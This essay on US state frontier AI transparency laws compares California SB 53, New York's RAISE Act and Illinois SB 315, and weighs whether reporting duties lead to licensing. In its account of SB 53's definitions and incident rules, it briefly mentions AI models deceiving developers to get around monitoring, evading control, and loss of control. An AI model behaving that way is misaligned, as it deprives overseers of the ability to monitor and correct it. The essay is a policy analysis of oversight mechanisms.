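# Do frontier AI transparency laws lead to licensing?

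## What the transparency laws require and what licensing would add

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. Some industry groups and accelerationists (people who want AI development to go faster) oppose the laws because they expect reporting duties to grow into licensing, under which no company could release a model without the government's permission. This is the slippery-slope objection. Many safety advocates object that the laws are too weak. Their weakness complaint is that if very powerful AI is near, a law requiring only disclosure does too little to prevent a catastrophe. Others hold the transparency-first position that disclosure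 should come now and binding rules later, if the evidence supports them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators usually define it by the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. All three states set the threshold at a total of 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach that total. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, traces the figure to an executive order President Biden issued in 2023.

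A transparency law makes developers publish or report information about their models and safety practices, but it does not let any authority block a release. Under licensing, a company needs an authority's approval before it can develop or release a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of licence. A deployment licence covers wide release, as licences in other high-risk industries do. A development licence would apply earlier, on the grounds that models can be stolen before release and that companies already use unreleased models internally.

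Licensing was a serious proposal in Washington before any state had a transparency law. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate his company supported licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment, and that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also testified for a licensing regime. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences that would depend on a developer's risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The state transparency laws now impose many of the same duties, so a list of duties cannot show whether a law is a licensing law.

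### Three questions and five degrees

A better test is what happens if the state doesn't respond. Under a transparency law, the developer can publish its documents and release the model even if no official has read them, whereas under licensing it can't release the model until the state approves it.

Licensing and transparency laws also place the burden of proof on different parties. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a system, modeled on the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power, in which companies must demonstrate safety before regulators give permission. Under a transparency law, a developer must give the state certain documents but doesn't have to demonstrate safety, and a state that suspects a violation has to bring a case and prove it.

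Another difference is whether an authority can refuse a release. Rules that grant this power usually also require developers to wait for approval, but they need not. A legislature could let developers go ahead if an agency did not respond within sixty days, and still let the agency veto the release during that time. Such a rule would be much closer to licensing than to disclosure, even though developers could proceed without a response.

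With these questions in hand, one can sort AI rules into five degrees:

1. Voluntary publication. Companies publish safety frameworks, their accounts of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, because they choose to. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which twenty companies have signed, rest on this basis. A company that changes its mind breaks no law.
2. Mandatory disclosure and incident reports. The law fines developers that fail to publish, fail to report or mislead the public, but it leaves the choice of safety measures to them.
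3. Independent audit. An outside body checks whether a developer does what its framework or the law says.
4. A substantive safety standard. The law itself forbids some level of risk. The developer still decides whether to release a model, and answers for the decision if it was wrong.
5. Prior approval, which is licensing. The developer may not go ahead until an authority agrees.

Two American bills have included a substantive standard. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature first passed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Neither ban is in force.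 SB 1047 would have combined its ban with required audits.

### California's SB 53

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, the law that California ended up with, which took effect on January 1, 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in the legislation archive AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers.

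Sources disagree on how many companies this covers, though by either account it is a handful. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also states that no current model reaches the threshold. Those claims could both be true only if the companies had started training runs of that size and finished none. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count at least has a date and a method, though it is still an outside estimate.

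The act's central term is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Smaller harms fall outside the definition, even if they are common.

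A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer would see a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

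The statute requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum level of safety. The Assembly committee noted that the July 2025 draft prescribed no particular standards for the plans, and the final text doesn't either. But the developer must follow its framework as well as disclose it. A company that skips safeguards it promised breaks the law, even though it chose them itself.

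Developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report is due before deployment or "concurrently with" it, so a company can publish the report and release the model at the same time, with no waiting period for officials to read it.

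Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights, theft of the weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

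Developers give some information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on incidents. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

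The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

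The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer can face the penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

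### New York and Illinois

New York's law is now close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment replaced the entire original article and dropped its ban on unreasonable risk. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as a significant step further because of its audits. The table compares the three acts as they now stand.

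| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
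| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Some published summaries differ from these figures. Brookings and the Future of Privacy Forum list New York's penalties as $10 million and $30 million, the amounts in the bill before its amendment. CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but the enrolled act sets it at 72 hours.

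The disclosure statement is the part of New York's law that looks most like a licence, but in substance it is registration. The Assembly's copy of the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file and payment of their share of the costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people. The section sets no safety test and gives the new office in the Department of Financial Services no stated power to reject a filing. A company that operates without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year.

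The New York office prescribes the form of the statement and may adopt rules to implement the act, including further reporting or publication requirements. The examples in the text all concern information, such as what developers should provide after an incident. The office could therefore make the disclosure requirements considerably more demanding by rule, but the section does not mention approval of models.

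The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same kind of filing and also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules, where it has deviated from them, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

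An audit of this kind can catch a company that ignores its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, because the act gives the auditor no safety standard to apply beyond what the company wrote. Unlike a licence, the audit happens once a year and is not tied to any particular release, so a developer can release several models between audits.

On the five degrees, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both mandatory disclosure laws, though New York's also requires registration, and SB 315 reaches independent audit. None of the three sets its own substantive safety standard or gives an authority the power to stop a release. They come closest by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model above some danger threshold without certain safeguards, and the company releases it anyway, the Attorney General can sue.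 But the penalty is a fine after the release, and a company that foresees the problem can rewrite its framework first if it publishes a justification.

This answer covers only legal powers. Developers might still wait for government approval that no statute requires, which is known as de facto licensing. The wording of these three acts does not show whether this will happen.

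## The case that reporting duties lead to licensing

People who make the slippery-slope objection can accept that none of the three state laws lets an official block a release. They worry about the law that comes next. Companies, investors and think tanks have argued this in letters, posts and podcasts, usually one part at a time. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A transparency law creates legal definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, an office that collects reports, and a constituency (officials, auditors, advocacy groups) with an interest in keeping and extending the rules.
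2. Once these exist, a legislature can pass a stricter law more easily than it could have from nothing.
3. The law's supporters say they want more.
4. Licensing would do great harm, and it would be hard to undo.

If this argument is right, one should oppose the transparency law even if its own duties impose little burden. The argument doesn't require licensing to be inevitable, or even likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that licensing would do society 100 units of harm and that a transparency law raises the chance of it from 10 to 15 percent. The law then does 5 units of expected harm, and it is worth passing only if it does more than 5 units of good. But the argument does require the law to raise the chance of licensing. If Congress would adopt licensing anyway after a bad enough accident, blocking SB 53 would not have prevented it.

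### The companies and trade groups that opposed SB 53

The most direct report of a feared slippery slope comes from a journalist. On September 10, 2025, with a vote on SB 53 due that week, Albergotti (2025) wrote in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed the bill as "the first step down an onerous slippery slope". He used his own words rather than quoting a company, and he did not say that the slope led to licensing.

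His main example was a warning that Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent to Governor Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), urged the state not to create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to a 1970 environmental review law that many people blame for California's housing shortage. Lehane did not mention SB 53 or licensing. He asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. He also wanted exemptions for smaller developers. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code, which Lehane described as similar to what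 California was considering, so he was objecting to duplication and cost rather than disclosure.

A day later OpenAI (2025) explained the comparison, writing that CEQA had made housing much harder to build "because its broader impacts weren't well understood". OpenAI feared that a single law would prove more burdensome in practice than lawmakers expected. This is a kind of slippery slope, but unlike the one in the argument above, it doesn't require a second law. Albergotti attributes CEQA's burden to long legal battles. SB 53 leaves less room for those because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

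The trade groups mostly objected to the paperwork. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. An analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress, quoted by Albergotti, complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is an objection to disclosure as a method, and it would hold even if no further law followed. Groups that offer to drop their opposition in return for amendments probably don't see the bill as a first step toward further regulation that they must block whatever its terms. By then lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the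 whistleblower protections.

Companies may have said more in private. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents were making their case mostly in the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rather than in public. But the complaints it lists are again needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The patchwork complaint continued after the bill became law. In *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, written for the startup lobbying group American Innovators Network, Day (2025) argued that fifty different compliance regimes would burden small companies most. She asked for a single national policy, which she thought could set high standards for safety and transparency.

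### David Sacks on permission

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until late March 2026, has come closer to making the full argument, though his targets have changed.

In October 2025 Sacks said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had supported SB 53, was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage, here by making it too expensive for rivals to comply. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups. He did not mention licensing in the lines Pietsch quotes.

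Sacks did so on the *All-In* podcast of March 27, 2026. In remarks that the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America published, he said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", under which companies would have to ask Washington before releasing a new model or selling AI chips anywhere in the world. Sacks was objecting to licensing itself. His remarks bear on whether reporting duties lead to licensing because he said a company that had backed the transparency law also wanted licensing, but he did not argue that the law would lead to it.

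Sacks made his clearest slippery-slope claim in May 2026, about voluntary testing. President Trump was about to sign an executive order under which companies could submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, relays a Politico report that Sacks warned the president that the scheme would act as de facto licensing and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Lawfare attributes the same fear to others in the industry.

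Trump postponed the order and signed a revised one on June 2. Sacks welcomed it in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Some people worried that the scheme might turn into an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs. Sacks replied that the order expressly forbids a licensing regime. He also called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", because companies could now take part without delaying a release. The shorter period does address his complaint about delay. It's harder to see how the ban on licensing addresses his other complaint, since a later president can replace an executive order, including any ban it contains.

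By August Sacks was arguing against any regulatory agency for AI. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He was again talking about testing and approval. Across these statements Sacks argues that licensing would be harmful, that a prominent supporter of state rules wants it, and that a voluntary federal scheme could grow into it. He does not say that publishing a safety framework leads to licensing.

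### Permissionless innovation

Other objectors start from a general principle about who should have to justify what. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, has long defended "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. In testimony to the House of Representatives, quoted in R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, Thierer warned that states were importing European rules that are "both preemptive and precautionary in character". He contrasts these with the American approach of letting people try things before regulating.

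On this view, a transparency law is already a step in the wrong direction because it imposes duties before anyone has shown harm. Thierer makes no prediction about licensing in the quoted testimony. The R Street column that quotes him comes closer. Its author considers most of California's new AI laws manageable but thinks that regulations "suffocate ideas a little at a time", and asks how an industry can thrive under a constant threat of more legislation. His worry is that many small rules add up to a heavy burden, even if none of them requires a permit.

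One can share the principle and still support SB 53. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for requiring disclosure and incident reporting rather than approval before deployment. The libertarian group argues that this leaves room to experiment and lets lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks. But it worries that the reports will become a formality. Large developers must file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter even if nothing has changed, and real warnings could get lost unless officials analyse the filings. The foundation warns that legislators might then turn to "heavier tools". This is also a slippery-slope argument, but here stricter regulation would follow from the law's failure rather than its success, which gives opponents of licensing a reason to make transparency work.

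### What Andreessen Horowitz hears as licensing

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has published the most detailed objections. It invests in startups, which it calls "Little Tech", so it has a financial interest in keeping their costs low.

It first opposed disclosure itself. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argued that broad transparency mandates would burden startups more than large companies, because the law punishes errors and a startup may not employ a lawyer. He also argued that many mandates would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A federal appeals court had blocked parts of two California laws on this ground, one requiring companies to assess the risks their services posed to children and the other requiring social media platforms to report on their content moderation. Perault expected courts to treat a duty to speculate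 about future AI risks in the same way. If he is right, courts could strike down parts of a law like SB 53, whether or not those parts would have led to licensing.

In place of such mandates he proposed a short fact sheet for each base model, and Axios reported that the firm was pitching the idea to policymakers around the country. The proposal later became part of *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, in which a16z asks Congress for a national transparency standard. Developers would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. Less powerful models would be exempt. The standard would require much less than SB 53, with nothing on catastrophic risk, safety frameworks or incidents. Still, a firm that asks for mandatory disclosure can't consistently hold that all mandatory disclosure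 leads to licensing. It would have to argue that reports about danger lead to licensing and reports about languages don't, which is plausible, since an agency would need reports about danger to judge whether a model was safe.

In the 2026 podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Perault and Collin McCune, who leads the firm's government affairs work, explained what they count as licensing. Perault gave the example of a federal benchmark that every frontier model has to pass before release. He said others might call that testing, but "We hear that as licensing". Such a benchmark fits the definition of licensing as prior approval, because a developer whose model fails may not release it. He then extended the word to voluntary schemes in which a company that obtains a certificate receives some protection from lawsuits. If the protection is valuable and certification is harder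 for startups, they fall behind even though nobody has forbidden them anything. Perault conceded that licensing is "probably not exactly the right term" for this, and it isn't, because an uncertified company could still release its model.

McCune came closest of anyone at the firm to describing a slippery slope. He said some bills and frameworks look innocuous but are "wolves in sheep's clothing" that people use as "beachheads to get things through". A beachhead is a small position that an army takes so it can land a larger force. But he was discussing voluntary certification. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that disclosure frameworks like SB 53 look fairly innocuous, but complained that they do little for safety and favour "the people with the most lawyers". McCune did not connect the two passages himself, though a reader could combine them into the full objection to SB 53.

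a16z's own roadmap is also in tension with the worry that reporting duties are a beachhead for licensing. It offers Congress the option of having a federal office test and benchmark dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control. A licensing agency would need such a benchmark. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, an essay sympathetic to oversight, describes the government benchmark in the June 2026 executive order as part of the scaffolding for a workable mandatory regime, even though the order disclaims licensing. If definitions and offices make licensing easier, the benchmark a16z proposes surely would too.

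### Whether supporters want more

The claim that supporters want more than reporting duties is largely true, and it is the easiest part of the argument to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the law "a first step" and criticizes it for having no systematic way to verify compliance. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". A section on audits in Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* is headed "The emerging consensus: Audits and licensing".

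Companies have also shifted their positions. By June 2026, less than a year after Lehane's warning to California about CEQA, OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's most important requirements include evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits.

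But "more" can mean many things besides licensing. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes SB 53 as a first step towards more transparency and says the law lacks verification. An audit would provide that without giving anyone a veto. The objector has to show that some supporters want prior approval in particular. The Brookings heading is better evidence of that than Newsom's remark, since Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53.

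Some of the demand for approval also has little to do with transparency laws. A Future of Life Institute poll that Kahn reported in May 2026 found that 87 percent of Republican voters favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Perault himself recalls a push for licensing in Congress that came before any state had a transparency law.

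### The harms that objectors expect from licensing

Sacks predicted that an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". The harm from a queue depends on how quickly models go out of date. If a developer released a model every three months and each review took 90 days, it would have a model under review almost all the time, and customers would always be using the previous version. Critics often point to the FDA. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* notes that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, about as many as ten years ago, while the number of experimental drugs in testing rose from about 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. These figures don't measure a queue, because drugs can fail in trials for reasons unrelated to the agency, and approvals could stay flat even if every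 reviewer worked quickly. The time between application and decision would be better evidence.

The main regulatory-capture argument is that regulation protects incumbents. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, argues that this happens because large companies can afford lawyers and fines while startups cannot. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. More than a thousand community banks have closed since it passed, and the biggest banks have grown. McCune gives no figures for the years before the act, so the closures alone can't show that the act caused them. On the podcast, he described a more specific danger, in which the ten largest AI companies write the safety tests, a regulator approves them, and a new competitor has to pass them.

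Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the charge in August 2026. Kahn quotes him as saying that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. SB 53, with its $500 million revenue threshold, fits this description. This is a good reply to the claim that disclosure laws crush startups, but a weaker one on licensing, because an exemption protects a company only while it stays small or behind the frontier. Under a licensing regime, a challenger that caught up with Anthropic would need the same licence, from an agency Anthropic had dealt with for years.

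The charge of regulatory capture doesn't depend on bad motives. Sacks allowed on the podcast that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, but said the rules would create barriers to competition "regardless". This makes his case stronger, since he only has to show what the rules would do. Kahn also disputes that the rules would have this effect, pointing out that San Francisco's restaurants face plenty of regulation and the city still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence about a market that already has only a handful of companies.

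Licensing would be especially awkward for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, so a cautious regulator might refuse an open release of a model it would permit in closed form. Regulators would also have to decide whether everyone who modifies an approved model needs a new licence. McCune claims that SB 1047 would have banned open source. He also writes of "backdoor bans" in the same essay, which suggests he has in mind duties that open developers could not meet. Amodei wrote in his August post that he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He also pointed out that open models only partly spread power, since running them also takes a lot of computing power.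 In the argument that followed the post, as Kahn reports, Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to hand out widely, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

Sacks argued that approval would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Lehane made a similar point about state rules in 2025, writing that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey them and would benefit from the burden on American rivals. Kahn answers that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. The James Madison Institute opposes approval, as Sacks does, but its own example weakens his argument. It says that light-touch rules in Beijing turned into a bottleneck for AI development. If so, China has constraints of its own, and the size of any American handicap depends on how slow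 each country's reviewers are.

The same institute fears that later governments would misuse a power to approve models. It argues that a choke point designed with good intentions becomes "a tool of political power for the administration that inherits it". The Cato Institute (2026) expects an FDA for AI to punish companies that are out of political favour, and sees a particular risk of retaliation because people use AI to produce speech. This harm would exist even if reviews were fast and fees were low. The concern applies much less to a transparency law, because a hostile official can demand documents and sue over missing ones but can't keep a model off the market.

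It is also the best reason to think that licensing would be hard to reverse, since each new administration would inherit leverage over a powerful industry and have little incentive to give it up. The objectors offer less evidence on this point than on the others. Their main example is CEQA, which Ronald Reagan signed as governor in 1970. By Albergotti's account, California was still trying to recover from its effects in 2025.

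## The case that transparency alone is too weak

Reason Foundation praised SB 53 because no official has to approve a model before its release. Many safety advocates criticize the law for the same reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the most specific version of this complaint in November 2025, when it opposed using SB 53 as the template for a federal law. It argued that a federal copy would lack a minimum safety standard and any way to verify compliance, keep the rules up to date or respond to emergencies.

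### Four gaps in SB 53

Under SB 53, nobody routinely checks whether a company follows its safety framework. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, so the state might catch only fairly egregious violations. If a company quietly skipped half of its promised tests, the state probably wouldn't find out unless an employee reported it. ARI pointed to audit bills in Illinois and Michigan as a remedy, and Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement.

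An audit doesn't help much if the company promised very little. According to ARI, a large developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that says the developer does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The developer would have to describe its inaction under each of the ten topics a framework must cover. Because the state could fine a rival that promised extensive tests and missed one, the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

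ARI adds that a company which finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the act to reduce it. The exception is when the company's framework promises to do so, but the company can rewrite the framework. ARI wants federal agencies to have the authority to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. It cited New York's RAISE Act as a better law because the bill banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but New York removed that ban four months later.

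The complaint about updating applies more to a federal copy of SB 53 than to SB 53 itself. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law when it becomes outdated, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when most members want to. ARI therefore wants an agency to be able to adjust which models and developers the law covers and what developers must report. The computation threshold, for example, could become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that developers need less computation than before to reach a given level of performance, and that some recent gains come from computation used while a model is running rather than during training. A model could therefore become dangerous without reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations.

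SB 53 also gives the authority that receives an urgent incident report no power over the model. ARI wants federal experts to plan for such emergencies and to have "appropriate legal authorities for their response", but it doesn't specify them. The obvious candidate is the power to order a company to take a model offline.

### Tobacco and independent verification

Governor Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report does not endorse any particular bill, but it states that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cites the history of tobacco as the reason. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed the harm. The first regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet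 that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

Bommasani and colleagues give a similar example from the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. They conclude that policymakers need independent bodies to verify what companies claim about their own risks. They add that they do not mean to attribute the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI developers, many of which have published safety frameworks voluntarily.

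These cases support audits better than they support licensing. The tobacco companies hid their research when no law required them to publish it, whereas SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and penalizes misleading ones. But the state can only punish a misleading summary if it discovers the deception, which took decades with tobacco. An auditor who could read the companies' internal documents would have discovered it much sooner, without needing the power to ban cigarettes.

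Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay from January 2026, criticizes SB 53 more broadly. The law requires companies to describe what they do about catastrophic risks, but not to prove that it works. The essay says the law "would not have prevented Chernobyl" but would have created an appearance of oversight. It gives SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of AI governance. One of the four is data stewardship, which SB 53 doesn't attempt to regulate, but leaving it out would only raise the average to 2.

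The essay is more useful on how disclosure is supposed to work: investors and customers abandon companies whose published practices look bad, shareholders press for reform, and other companies behave better to protect their reputations. The essay questions whether this pressure can restrain some of the world's most powerful companies. The pressure is also slow, because someone has to read a framework, notice what is missing and persuade other people to care before the company has any reason to change. A delay of several years may be tolerable for nutrition labels, but whether it is tolerable for frontier AI depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive.

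### The argument from short timelines

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that AI systems smarter than the smartest humans could arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, and that the current course carries an unacceptably high chance of human extinction. They consider the present similar to a future of light government intervention, which they rate as high risk for both misuse and loss of control. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand.

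The argument for setting up licensing early depends on how long it takes to set up. Suppose that a legislature needs one year to pass a law, that the new agency needs two more to hire experts and develop tests, and that clear evidence of danger appears one year before a catastrophic system does. A government that waits for the evidence will get the power to stop the system two years too late. A transparency law might reveal the danger sooner, but in this example it would have to do so at least two years sooner. The power to stop a release must therefore exist before the evidence is complete.

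This argument doesn't require anyone to be sure that superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) is near. Barnett and Scher say it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to, even without a consensus that it should. An open letter by employees of frontier AI companies also separated being able to intervene from deciding to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this allowed people to sign if they supported preparing to intervene but didn't think the evidence yet justified intervention.

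Opponents of licensing would argue that a power can be dangerous even while it goes unused. The James Madison Institute objected that each new administration inherits the choke point, whatever its designers intended. An Off Switch would have the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because it would cover development as well as release. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recognises part of this concern and says that a halt must be designed so that it can be reversed once safety is assured. But a government that wanted to keep the power could always claim that safety was not yet assured.

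Another argument for acting early is that enforcement may become harder. According to an essay in the magazine Persuasion, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could within a few years make superintelligence so cheap to build that governments could no longer monitor the work. If so, a government that waited would have more evidence but less ability to act on it. This argument is more speculative than the one from lead times because it depends on a forecast about hardware as well as one about AI.

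Many people who argue from short timelines want something other than licensing. In *Announcing* (2026), MIRI says it aims to inform people of the need for a global halt. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Under a permanent ban, a developer couldn't obtain approval however safe its system was. A statement from the Future of Life Institute comes closer to licensing. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people have signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. Like a licence, this prohibition would put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, but the statement names no authority to decide when they had met it.

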